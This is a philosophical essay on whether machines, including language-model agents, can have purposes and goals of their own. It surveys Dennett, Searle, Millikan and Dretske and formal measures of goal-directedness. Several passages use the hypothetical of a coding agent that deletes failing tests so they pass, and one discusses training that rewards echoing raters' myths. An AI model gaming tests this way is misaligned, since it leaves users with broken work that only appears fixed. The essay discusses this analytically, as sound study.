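Dennett is willing to say that a thermostat believes the room is cold and wants it to be warmer, as long as nobody takes this to mean much. If the thermostat sits above a radiator, we can say that it falsely believes the whole room is warm, or that it correctly believes the air around it is warm. He would deny that any deep fact about the thermostat determines which description is correct.

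For the agent built on a language model, unlike the other three devices, the intentional stance is often the only practical one. Its user cannot trace billions of numerical operations, but can assume that the agent wants to find a fault and believes it is in the file named in an error message, and so predict that the agent will open that file. To the extent that such predictions are reliable and cover a wide range of cases, Dennett's account implies that the agent really has those beliefs and desires. Users may still disagree about whether it wants to fix the program or only to make the tests pass. Searle would say that it wants neither. On Dennett's view, the users should look at what the agent does when a test is wrong, or when deleting a test would be easier than repairing the fault. The interpretation that predicts these cases better is the correct one, and if both keep failing equally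 often but in different cases, there is nothing more to know about what the agent wants.

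## Whether a machine's purpose can be its own or only its maker's

Searle and Dennett disagree about the language-model agent partly because they disagree about whether a purpose can belong to a machine. Both accept that people gave the pendulum clock its purpose. They dispute whether machines can get purposes in any other way, and whether human purposes are so different from those of machines.

### A coin detector in Panama

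In a 1987 essay, Dennett describes the "two-bitser" (from "two bits", old slang for a quarter), a device in an American drinks machine designed to accept quarters and reject everything else. A quarter puts the device into a physical state, which he labels Q, and the machine accepts the coin. A metal slug of the right size and weight also puts it into state Q. People call that a mistake, but the slug produces Q by the same laws of physics as the quarter. Dennett says that only the shared intentions of the people who design, own and use the device make it a detector of quarters rather than of quarters-or-slugs.

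Now somebody ships the device to Panama. Between 1966 and 1984, American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, and ordinary vending machines can't tell the two coins apart. The device goes on working as before, but different coins now count as its errors:

| What drops in | State of the device | In the United States | In Panama |
|---|---|---|---|
| US quarter | Q | Correct | Mistake |
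| Quarter-balboa | Q | Mistake | Correct |
| Slug | Q | Mistake | Mistake |

Dennett considers the first balboa that a coin-detecting device accepts in Panama. If the local Pepsi franchise-holder chose the device because it could detect balboas, he thinks the acceptance is correct. If the device reached Panama by accident, he thinks its first acceptance means nothing, though that will change as soon as someone sees that the device is useful. He agrees here with Millikan, who ties a thing's function to what it was selected for, but he doesn't think history always settles what a thing is for. If someone tries to make a pocket watch and produces something useless as a watch but superb as a paperweight, Dennett sees no need for a single right answer about what it is for.

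Fodor dismissed the two-bitser as irrelevant because he agreed with Searle that artefacts have only derived intentionality. Dennett replies that people have only derived intentionality too. He imagines a tribe with a word, "glug", for the explosive gas in their marshes, which has always been methane. A visitor shows them acetylene, and they call it glug. They are wrong if "glug" means methane and right if it means any gas of that general kind, but they know no chemistry, and nothing they have said or done favours either meaning. A believer in original intentionality may insist that they must have meant one or the other, but Dennett thinks there is nothing more to find out. He is persuasive about glug, but it doesn't follow that human meanings are as open as the two-bitser's. The tribe certainly didn't mean water, and moving them to Panama would not change that, although the same move can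 change what the two-bitser's states mean.

### A machine that adds

The American philosopher Saul Kripke argued in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) that a machine's physical states do not determine which mathematical function it computes.

An adding machine has two wheels, one for tens and one for units. Someone enters 47 and then 38, and it shows 75 instead of 85 because the lever that should carry a 1 to the tens wheel has snapped. If the machine is meant to add, it has malfunctioned. But people who enciphered messages by hand used to add digits without carrying, and by their rule 75 is right, so a cipher clerk might have ordered a machine with no working lever. Kripke concludes that whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on what its designer intended, so we can't tell from its actual behaviour which function it is supposed to compute. The machine is also finite.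 Even with a working lever, it couldn't display a total above 99, so its behaviour would fit both addition and any rule that agrees with addition up to 99 and differs above that.

Kripke was attacking a theory about people, which says that what someone means by "plus" consists in how that person is disposed to answer addition problems. People are also finite, and they make mistakes such as forgetting to carry.

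Edward Stabler replied in 1987 that the ordinary account of computing needs only a small addition. A machine computes a function if it *would* give the right values under normal conditions and with enough memory. This addition deals well with the limit of 99 but less well with the lever, because the clerk and the accountant disagree about which condition of the lever is normal.

Millikan's 1990 reply to Kripke goes further, using the example of male hoverflies, which intercept females by turning through an angle that depends on how fast the female's image crosses the eye. No fly has met every possible speed, so many rules fit all the flights so far, including rules with a strange exception for the untested speeds. Millikan holds that the fly is supposed to follow the simple rule, because that rule explains how its ancestors caught their mates and the exception adds nothing to that explanation.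 Nobody designed the fly, and it has no idea of the rule. A sceptic can ask why the simpler explanation is the correct one, but that doubt applies to explanation in general. If Millikan is right, Kripke has shown that a machine's present physical state cannot define what counts as a breakdown, but he has not shown that only a designer can define it.

### Four hundred years asleep

In Dennett's other thought experiment, someone wants to see the 25th century and can do so only by lying unconscious in a cooled capsule until 2401. A fixed installation would be at risk if someone decided to build a motorway there, so the sleeper builds a giant robot to carry the capsule out of danger and find energy. The sleeper cannot foresee what problems the robot will meet over four centuries, so it has to make its own plans. Other people may have sent out robots too, and it will have to compete with them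 for fuel or form alliances. It will need to keep track of its own states, and it could tell anyone who asked what it was doing and why. Another robot might persuade it to abandon its mission.

Anyone who thinks artefacts have only derived intentionality must say that this robot does not really plan or decide anything. Dennett answers with a comparison from the biologist Richard Dawkins, who described living things as survival machines for their genes. Natural selection shaped human beings as the sleeper shaped the robot, and people also pursue aims that do their genes no good. Dennett therefore argues that if the robot's purposes are merely derived, ours are too.

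The obvious difference is that the sleeper wants to wake up in 2401, whereas natural selection has no wants or intentions to pass on. Dennett admits that it looks embarrassing to derive real intentionality from something that has it only figuratively. He replies that the derivation has to end somewhere, and that a process that represents nothing is a good place.

This account of where purposes come from is reasonable, but it stretches the word "derived". A signpost is about Leeds because somebody who could already think about Leeds put it up. If selection has no thoughts, human thoughts did not get their content that way. They would be among the first things to have content, which is close to what many people mean by "original". Dennett's conclusion follows only if "derived" means "owed to something outside", a sense broad enough to cover how a river gets its course from the hills.

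His argument still weakens a common reason for denying that machines have purposes of their own, which is that somebody made them for a purpose. If we discovered that a visiting engineer had bred the first human beings to carry stone, few people would conclude that their ancestors had never wanted anything. A product's wants can differ from its maker's intentions, at least when the product is complicated enough to have wants.

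### The case for original intentionality

In *Defending Non-Derived Content*, Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa find four claims in Dennett: that humans lack original intentionality, that they have only the derived kind, that there is no distinction between the two, and that there is no such thing as original intentionality. They argue that he establishes none of these for the contents of thoughts. The second and third claims also conflict, since saying that humans have *only* derived intentionality requires the distinction that the third rejects.

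Adams and Aizawa hold that thoughts have content first, and that language, street signs and other artefacts get theirs from thoughts. They allow that people may be born with some innate representations, but point out that the genes do not use them, so they are not representations *for* the genes. The genes differ in this from the sleeper, who could wake up and read the robot's maps.

They need to explain how thoughts come to have content. Menary (2010) objects that they have no naturalistic theory of this, and calls that a "glaring hole" in their account of cognition. A theory of this kind would matter for machines too, because it would give conditions for having content in one's own right, which we could then check a machine against.

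Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, disputes the biology in Dennett's argument. He argues that when people call a computer's intentionality derived, they mean that the programmer's design is enough to explain what its states are for. An outside factor that explains only part of this would not make the intentionality derived. Nanay's shirt, for example, is white partly because he avoided spilling coffee on it, but nobody would call its colour derived. For the comparison with humans to hold, natural selection would have to be enough to explain what human minds are for, and Nanay gives two reasons to doubt that it is.

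Sober holds that selection only removes things. On his view, an animal has a useful trait because it inherited the trait from its mother, who had it through a mutation. The death of an uncle who lacked the trait does not explain why the animal has it. Karen Neander replies that selection does help to explain traits when it is *cumulative*, meaning that each round builds on changes kept from the last. Nanay presents the dispute as unresolved and says that Dennett needs Neander to be right.

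Nanay's own argument is that designing a corkscrew to open bottles is enough to give that corkscrew its function, whereas selection worked on earlier hearts and not on this one. This heart can inherit their function only if it is the same type of thing, and he thinks nobody can say what makes it so without going round in a circle:

- Function can't define the type, since function is what we are trying to explain.
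- Shape can't define it, because the hearts of fish and crocodiles differ and a malformed heart is still a heart.
- Descent can't define it either. An eagle's wing and the foreleg of an ancient amphibian belong to one line of descent, but one is a wing and the other is a leg.
- Counting only recent ancestors doesn't help, because how far back "recent" goes depends on when the function changed.

This would count against Millikan as much as against Dennett, but it seems avoidable if we trace the forelimb back through its line of descent and ask which of its effects kept it in existence in each period. The answer is walking for the amphibian and flying for the eagle, and nobody has to decide beforehand what counts as a wing.

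The other half of Nanay's comparison has held up less well, because he assumes that a programmer's design explains what a program's states are for. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Its internal states came about through training, and no programmer chose them. Nanay says that his argument doesn't show that computers can't think, and that answering the question requires looking at how they work.

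### Dretske's learning machine

Fred Dretske thought that engineers could not build a machine with original intentionality, but that a machine might acquire it afterwards by learning.

Dretske distinguishes functions that people assign from functions that arise naturally. A doorbell is supposed to ring when someone presses the button. If a short circuit rings it, the ring is misleading only because of what people use doorbells for. Learning, he argues, can produce a function that nobody assigned. Suppose that a state inside an animal tends to occur when food is near, and that acting on this state brings a reward. The reward strengthens the link between the state and the action. From then on, the state controls the action *because* it indicated food, and he concludes that it has acquired the function of indicating food.

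A thermostat could learn how early to start the boiler so that the house reaches 20 degrees by seven in the morning. It would try various start times, keep those that work, and come to start earlier when an outdoor sensor gives a low reading. On Dretske's account, that reading would then have the function of indicating how slowly the house will warm up, even if the engineers never thought of using it that way. The engineers did decide what counts as success, but animals didn't choose what they find rewarding either, so this alone doesn't set the thermostat apart from animals.

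Fodor objected that Dretske's account needs a moment when learning ends and meaning becomes fixed, since only then can a wrong cause count as a mistake. He doubted that there is such a moment, and even a definite end to learning would not be enough. A child who learned the word "horse" from horses alone might later apply it to a cow in fog. But a cow in fog would have had the same effect during the lessons if the child had seen one. The child therefore seems to have learned to respond to anything that is either a horse or a cow in fog, in which case the later response is not a mistake.

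Training a neural network does have something like a definite end, when the engineers stop adjusting the weights and release the product. But they may start again next month, and the stopping date can depend on the budget. The cow example is as much of a problem as before, because the final weights already determine how the network would respond to pictures nobody has shown it.

A better answer to Fodor is that a system learning from feedback can make errors before its training ends. If only horses bring a reward, a learner that responds to a cow during training has already made a mistake. What earns the reward sets the standard, not whatever triggers the response. This account fits neural networks, whose training measures error from the first example.

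Dennett objected to Dretske that if learning can give a state its function within one lifetime, natural selection should be able to do the same over many. A newly hatched cuckoo, for example, rolls the other eggs out of the nest without having learned to, and the behavior has a clear purpose. Dretske accepted that on his view there are no innate beliefs. This is a serious drawback, and Millikan's theory avoids it by treating both learning and evolution as sources of function.

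### Does training select?

A theory is *teleosemantic* if it explains what an internal state is about by what the state is for. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) explains why such theories are attractive. When a dog causes activity in a brain, the light reflected from the dog and the image on the retina cause it too. Causation alone therefore doesn't determine which of the three the activity represents, but function might. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, supporters usually take functions to come from natural selection or "some other similar process". For machines, the question is whether training is similar enough to natural selection.

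Training compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and expresses the shortfall as a number, the loss L. It then changes each weight w to

w′ = w − η ∂L/∂w,

where ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight rises, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. If the loss rises at a rate of 3 and η is 0.01, the weight goes down by 0.03. The program does this for all the weights at once and repeats it a great many times.

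Models do not reproduce or die during training, but *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) suggests that training selects from the variety in their random starting weights. It also notes that training has no repeated rounds of fresh variation. Changes in training do accumulate, since each step starts where the last one stopped, so the lack of fresh variation may not rule out cumulative selection, the only kind that Neander defends as an explanation of traits. Training is closer to learning than to natural selection. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who counts learning from feedback as a source of functions, alongside natural selection and contribution to a system's own persistence.

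Another difference is that evolution keeps variants that have already done well, while the formula calculates what a small change *would* do and makes the change before it has had any effect. A strict follower of Millikan might hesitate over the first step. But after thousands of steps, a weight stays near its value because moving away would have made the results worse, and that looks enough like being there because of what it does.

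*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantics explains the content of states in a system that already uses them, but not how such a system arises. A network with random weights has no parts that use one another's states in any organized way. So besides Fodor's question of when learning ends, there is the question of when the network first has states that learning can give content to.

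### What training selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that training can give a language model states that are about the world, whatever its users think. The model's immediate function is to predict the next piece of text, and success at that depends only on words. But developers usually train it further on people's preferences between answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that if judges rank pairs of answers only by how true they are, and training makes the preferred answers more likely, this training reinforces internal states because they carry information about the world. Carrying that information therefore becomes their function. A model can have such states even if it sometimes invents facts.

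Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that training a network only to predict can give its internal patterns a function. Researchers trained a small network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found patterns in its activity that recorded which squares were "mine", "yours" or empty. When they altered the pattern for one square, the predicted moves changed to match. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the patterns have the function of tracking the board. They expect training on ordinary text, which has no such strict rules, to produce patterns with such functions only in limited areas.

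They also accept an awkward consequence, similar to that of the Swampman case. If a network's random starting weights happened to match a trained model's exactly, its states would have no functions and its answers would be about nothing, although a short period of further training would begin to change that.

Two replies dispute what the training selects for. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that the states of a model trained only on prediction represent which words occur together, and that further training redirects them towards human beliefs rather than the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, adds that teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals that had to feed and flee, whereas a language model's history connects it with the world through human raters.

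The objection has force wherever the raters are wrong. If most of them believe a popular myth, training rewards the model for repeating it, and a state that tracked the truth would do worse than one that tracked the raters' opinion. By Sober's distinction, training selects *for* agreement with raters, and it selects true answers only when the raters know the truth. Coelho Mollo and Millière can point out that most people can think about enriched uranium even though they have never encountered it and only learned about it from others. That shows that a connection borrowed from other people can be enough for reference, but not that the state's function is to track the truth rather than the raters' opinion.

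The objection matters less for a software agent trained with automatic tests instead of raters, because whether a program passes a test doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But the earlier problem returns in another form, since passing the tests is not the same as repairing the program.

### The trainer's purpose and the network's

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes setting the training history aside. An AI system has a *deployment function* if people design, deploy or use it to do something, and the function of each part is whatever it contributes to that. A chatbot that a company uses to answer factual questions is for answering them, even if it was trained to predict text. The paper argues that engineers can give functions to parts they don't understand, and uses the example of Roman concrete, which lasts in seawater because certain minerals in it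 form plates that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would last, so according to the paper, forming plates was the minerals' function.

Unlike Cummins' causal roles, deployment functions allow for malfunction, because people's intentions determine what the whole system is supposed to do. Deployment functions also make every AI system a two-bitser. If a company moves an agent from repairing software to looking for security holes, some of its states may change function even though nothing inside it has changed. The paper treats independence from history as an advantage, because researchers who study a network's insides mostly want to know how it performs its current task and where it will fail.

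Suppose an agent's training happened to reward deleting failing tests, and the agent later deletes a user's test. It has malfunctioned relative to the function it was deployed to serve, but its habits survived training partly because they led it to delete tests. The user can tell from the deployment function that something has gone wrong, but the training history is a better guide to why it happened and when it will happen again.

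Neither the engineers nor the user wanted tests deleted. So if the habit of deleting them has a purpose, no one gave it that purpose, and the engineers' choice of reward does not make it theirs. Millikan's and Dretske's theories allow for such functions, which belong to the machine in the sense that they don't come from anyone's intentions. Searle would say that training caused the habit but gave it no purpose.

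Some philosophers set a stricter condition for a purpose to be a thing's own. *Constructing a Naturalistic Theory of Intentionality* (van Hateren, 2020) traces aboutness to a process inside each organism that estimates the organism's chances of surviving and reproducing, and changes the organism accordingly. Van Hateren admits that no independent evidence yet exists for such a process. On a theory like his, training would not be enough to give a machine its own purposes, because the score that shapes the agent measures how well it does a task rather than how well the agent itself is faring.

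## Whether every machine can be read as pursuing some goal

If an agent's habit of deleting tests can have a purpose that nobody gave it, we still have to work out what that purpose is, usually by looking for a goal that fits the agent's behaviour. But if every possible behaviour fits some goal, we learn nothing about the agent by finding one. Dennett's lectern, which supposedly wants to stay where it is, was a small case of this problem. A more general version comes from a dispute about computer programs.

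### The rock and the wall

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object runs every program of a simple kind, one with a fixed number of states and rules for passing from one to the next. Philosophers usually illustrate his argument with a rock:

1. A program alternates once a minute between two states, A and B.
2. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because its surroundings keep affecting it. Over four minutes it passes through the states r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄.
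3. Let "A" mean being in r₁ or r₃, and let "B" mean being in r₂ or r₄.
4. The rock then goes through A, B, A and B, as the program requires.

Searle similarly argued in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* that the wall behind him could be said to run WordStar, an early word processor, because so many molecules are moving in it that some pattern in their movements matches the program's structure. He concluded that running a program is observer-relative, even for a brain.

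The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a program also determines what would happen in circumstances that never arise. A word processor that has just displayed a "k" would have displayed a "j" if someone had pressed the "j" key instead. Putnam's labels cover only what the rock actually did, so they don't ensure that the rock would have followed the program from a different starting point. Searle had already allowed that a stricter definition of computation might exclude the wall, though he thought computation would still be observer-relative.

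Chalmers also found that his requirement was too weak for programs that take no input. An object with a clock and a dial can meet it for any such program, because the clock provides a new physical state at every step and each dial setting provides a separate series of states for a different starting point. He therefore also required the parts of a program's state to correspond to separate parts of the machine. A rock is very unlikely to meet that condition for WordStar.

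### A goal for every behaviour

One might hope to exclude empty goals in the same way, by asking what a system would do in other circumstances. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, built that requirement in from the start and still found a goal for every system. Their mathematical framework, inspired by Dennett, has three parts:

- The *policy* describes how the system would respond, and with what probabilities, to every possible sequence of inputs.
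- The *imagined environment* receives the system's actions and sends it inputs. It represents what an observer takes the system to believe about its surroundings, and it need not resemble the real ones.
- The *success signal* is an event that may occur at any step in the imagined environment. The system does not receive the signal, but the observer takes its goal to be that success should occur at least once.

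An observer may attribute these beliefs and this goal to the system if no other policy would be more likely to succeed in the imagined environment. In that case, the system behaves as a perfectly rational agent would.

McGregor and colleagues show that every system can be read as pursuing some goal in at least one way. The easiest way is to assume an environment in which the system cannot succeed whatever it does. No policy is then better than any other, so even a rock counts as a rational agent. This reading predicts nothing, since any other behaviour would have been just as rational.

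A more informative reading *specifies* the system's behaviour, which means that the system's policy is the only best one given the beliefs and goal in the reading. Anyone who knew these could work out what the system would do. McGregor and colleagues prove that such a reading exists for exactly the deterministic systems, those that always respond in the same way to the same history of inputs. A system that tosses a coin to choose between two plans, for example, has no such reading. If the plans have success chances of 0.6 and 0.4, the system's chance is the average, 0.5, so always following the first plan would be better. If the plans are equally good, following either would do as well as tossing the coin, so the coin toss is not the only best policy.

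For deterministic systems, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, give a general recipe. Applied to a clock that has stopped at twenty past four, it goes like this:

1. Each minute, the clock either moves its hand or leaves it where it is. Its policy is to leave it, whatever happens.
2. In the imagined environment, there is a ¾ chance of success every minute, as long as the hand has not moved.
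3. If the hand moves, success becomes impossible from the next minute on.
4. With a still hand, the probability of having had no success after *n* minutes is (¼)ⁿ. This shrinks towards zero, so a hand that never moves is certain to succeed in the end.
5. If the hand first moves in minute *n*, there have been only *n* chances of success. The probability that all of them failed is again (¼)ⁿ, but now there are no more chances. If the hand moves in the third minute, for example, the clock fails with probability 1/64.

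Staying still is therefore the only policy certain to succeed. The imagined environment also sends every possible input with some probability, including a knock on the case, so a clock that would restart when knocked would do slightly worse than one that would not. The reading thus covers what the clock *would* do, and a reply like Chalmers' does not exclude it. The exact figure of ¾ doesn't matter as long as it is neither 0 nor 1. If success were certain in the first minute, for instance, nothing the clock did afterwards would make a difference.

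For a clock that loses ten minutes a day, the same recipe makes losing ten minutes a day the only perfect policy. No deterministic machine can malfunction on this reading, because the recipe takes whatever the machine does as the standard. The theorem also oddly allows a stopped clock to have a goal that specifies its behaviour when an agent that repairs software may have none, because agents built on language models usually choose their words partly by chance.

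Requiring beliefs to change sensibly over time does not exclude the trivial reading either. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a policy is the best one now, the rest of it after each step is the best one for an updated set of beliefs. The update follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, except that the system must also assume that it has not yet succeeded. This assumption is reasonable for an agent that needs to succeed only once and cannot tell whether it has, because its choices matter only if it hasn't. After an hour, we can still read the stopped clock as believing that it has not yet succeeded and that moving would ruin its chances.

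The theorem about determinism changes if the observer assumes that the system has limited abilities. Suppose a driver must leave a motorway at the second of many identical exits but cannot remember having passed any. Always driving on and always turning off both fail. A driver who drives on with probability *p* at each exit succeeds with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of ¼ at *p* = ½. Tossing a coin at each exit is therefore the only best policy for a driver without a memory.

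McGregor and colleagues see it as a strength of their framework that one system can have many readings. They also admit that the framework leaves out an important part of Dennett's view, because it provides no way to judge some readings as better or more natural than others. They doubt that anyone would find it useful to explain a real agent's behavior by saying that the agent believes it must do exactly what it does. They suspect that limits on memory and reasoning may help explain why some readings are better, but they have only begun to study this.

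Dennett can reject the trivial reading because, as he said of the lectern, it yields no new predictions. It doesn't shorten the description either, because to describe the stopped clock's imagined environment we first have to describe everything the clock would do. Similarly, we can draw a curve through any set of measurements without inferring that all curves are equally good theories. The theorem shows that having *some* goal is trivial, but leaves open whether we can learn something about a machine from a particular goal that someone proposes before seeing its behaviour.

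### Whether the inner states fit

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, look at a machine's internal states as well as its behaviour. An interpretation in their sense assigns each internal state a belief, in the form of probabilities for the various states that a hidden world might be in. It also includes a model of how that world works and a reward for each action. The interpretation is consistent if it passes two checks:

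- Whenever an input moves the machine from one internal state to another, the new state's belief is what Bayes' rule yields from the old belief and the input.
- The machine's output in each state is the best action for an agent with that belief and those rewards.

Their example is a machine whose internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that a hidden world is in state 1 rather than state 2. Suppose the number is 0, so the machine is certain of state 2. According to the model, the world then has an even chance of moving to state 1. A certain signal follows with probability 0.2 if the world is in state 1 and 0.6 if it is in state 2. After that signal, the probability of state 1 should be

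(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25.

When the machine receives the signal, its rule changes its number from 0 to 0.25, so the interpretation passes the check at this step.

The test can exclude a particular interpretation of a simple device. Suppose someone says that a thermostat with only two internal states, "on" and "off", uses a sensor that is right nine times out of ten to work out whether the room is cold. If the room does not change, and was equally likely to be cold or not at first, one cold reading should raise the probability that it is cold to 0.9, and a second should raise it to about 0.99. But the thermostat is in the same "on" state after each reading, and one state can't stand for two beliefs, so the interpretation is inconsistent.

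However, another interpretation of the same thermostat will pass. In it, the imagined world is a copy of the machine that responds to inputs exactly as the machine does, and the best action is always whatever the machine does in that state. The machine then always has a true belief about its copy and always earns the reward. This works for any deterministic machine, so looking inside the machine does not rule out trivial interpretations. Biehl and Virgo do not require the imagined world to resemble the real one, because they are asking whether beliefs are consistent, not whether they are correct. They even allow an interpretation in which a machine without outputs affects its imagined world.

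### Strange goals or poor planning

McGregor and colleagues assume that the system is rational and let its beliefs vary. If we know a system's surroundings but not how rational it is, its behavior can also fit more than one goal. The boy at the lemonade stand who gives too little change may want to give the right amount but be bad at sums, or he may be good at sums and want to keep two cents.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide whatever produces a person's behaviour into a *reward function*, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and carelessness. They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if we choose the right planner. More observations do not help, because the proof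 assumes we know what the person would do in every situation.

An obvious remedy is Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. They show that three absurd explanations come out among the simplest. Applied to an agent that deletes a failing test, they are these:

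- The agent wants nothing, and its planner would produce the same behaviour whatever it wanted.
- The agent wants to do exactly what it does at every moment, and its planner always finds the best action.
- The agent wants *not* to do what it does at every moment, and its planner always finds the worst action.

Suppose the shortest description of the agent's behaviour takes 10,000 bits. If a planner and a reward function fit that behaviour, running the planner on the reward function reproduces it, so no such pair can be much shorter than 10,000 bits. Each absurd explanation needs only a few bits more than the behaviour itself, so no explanation is much simpler than the absurd ones. This depends on using a programming language in which operations such as finding the best action are short. The comparison could come out differently in an artificial language, and nobody has settled which languages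 are reasonable.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanations people would accept are much more complicated. A reasonable account of a person's preferences must specify how far they depart from rationality in every kind of decision. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so an account that settles such questions seems to contain information that is not in the behaviour.

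Dennett could reply to part of this. The shortest description of a chess computer's moves may well be "whatever gives the best chance of checkmate". Someone who says the computer wants nothing still needs that description to say how it behaves, so they use the goal while denying that there is one, and anyone who wants to predict the moves can ignore the denial.

That reply does not help with another of their results. For every explanation that fits a person's behaviour, there is another of about the same length in which the person wants the exact opposite, but the planner reverses those wants before acting on them, with the same skill and biases. Both predict the same behaviour, but someone trying to help the person would do opposite things depending on which they accepted. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts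 as sensible planning, and that they cannot have learned these from behaviour alone. Evidence about how a machine works inside might still reduce the uncertainty. If engineers could see that a program compares the likely results of its options and picks the one with the highest score, they would have a reason, which its behaviour doesn't provide, to reject the opposite reading.

### Agent or device

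Researchers have also tried to measure how much is gained by attributing a goal. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two hypotheses about a system. If it is a *device*, a direct rule links what it receives to what it does. If it is an *agent*, it acts more or less well in pursuit of some goal. Their observer starts with even odds and then applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

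A hypothesis that makes the observed behaviour more probable also allows a shorter code for it, so comparing hypotheses by how probable they make the behaviour is close to Dennett's comparison of descriptions.

They tried the method on a yellow triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Treated as a device, the triangle follows a table that determines its next move from its last move and what is in front of it. There are about 280 trillion such deterministic tables, and the observer also allows for exceptions. Treated as an agent, the triangle wants to reach one of the balloons and takes the best route, apart from some proportion of mistakes.

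When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured an agent by about 940 to 1. When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the 36 it needed, they favoured an agent by nearly 100,000 to 1, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and a simple table would have been unlikely to get there at all. For a triangle that ran in circles, the odds favoured a device by more than 100 million to 1. A triangle that moved at random for 100 steps had a 92 per cent probability of being a device, although neither hypothesis fitted it well.

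Orseau and colleagues avoid the trivial readings by including only four goals, none of which is "to move exactly as it moves". The observer chooses which assumptions to make, and such choices can reverse the result. In one trial, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. An observer who allowed agents to change goals concluded that the triangle was an agent, but one who assumed that agents keep the same goal would have called it a device, with odds of about a trillion to 1.

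Orseau and colleagues also consider an observer with unlimited computing power who allows for every possible program and gives shorter ones a higher prior probability. For that observer, the evidence for agency can only grow up to a limit, because any agent can be described as a device by a program that includes a general method of planning, which adds only a fixed length. If the observer also penalizes programs that take a long time to run, almost everything may look like an agent, because the penalty counts the computing time of devices but not the time agents spend planning. They suggest correcting for this by making complicated goals less probable, for instance by counting their length twice. They accept that the resulting probability is subjective and depends on the observer's background knowledge.

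They describe a thermostat as on a "knife edge" because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. By contrast, the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the position on the board, but a mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that the method had been tried only in small grid worlds, and attempts experiments in more complex environments.

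### How much a goal helps to predict

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares predictions based on a goal with pure chance instead of with a mechanical rule. Its measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by treating its options as equally likely. The paper states the goal as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is.

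To allow for incompetent agents, they consider every level of success that a policy could reach. For each level they take the most random policy that reaches it, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of competence. For a single decision, this policy chooses option *d* in situation *s* with probability

q(d | s) = exp(β·u(d, s)) / Σ exp(β·u(d′, s)),

where u(d, s) is the expected utility of the option and the sum covers all the options d′. The number β measures competence. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the policy picks the best option more and more reliably. The measure is then

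MEG = max E[ Σ ( log q(D | s) − log (1/n) ) ].

Here D is the decision the system takes, n is the number of options, and the sum covers all the system's decisions. E is the average over the system's actual behaviour, and "max" means we use the q that best predicts that behaviour.

Suppose a system takes the better of two actions 90 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives that action a probability of 0.9, and chance gives it 0.5, so the score in bits is

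0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531.

MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which make this value 0.37. In their own example, a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19 in their units, or 0.28 bits.

| How often it takes the better action | Score per decision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 80% | 0.28 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits |
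| 99% | 0.92 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 0% | 1 bit |

The last two rows are correct. Because β can be negative, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese is as predictable as one that always runs towards it. This is the problem of opposite goals again. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give a negative score to a system that does worse than chance. That would make sense, but it assumes that agents usually do better than chance at getting what they want, which is the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann say we need.

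Scores add up over decisions, so a thermostat that followed its rule on 990 of 1,000 occasions would score about 919 bits for the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees, if every decision mattered equally. Orseau and colleagues would find no clear evidence that the same thermostat was an agent. The two results are compatible because the score compares the goal with chance, while Orseau and colleagues compare it with a simple rule.

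The measure also shows why some silly goals fail, such as a stopped clock's supposed goal of misleading the household. A clock whose hand jumped about at random would also be wrong nearly all the time, so this goal gives us hardly any reason to expect the hand to stay still. MacDermott and colleagues observed a similar effect in a simulated world where an agent has to reach a target without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the target, the score for reaching it fell, because more ways of behaving would have succeeded. The score stayed higher when they had a program search for the best-fitting utility function instead, because the agent always went to the nearest part of the target and a narrower goal predicted its path better.

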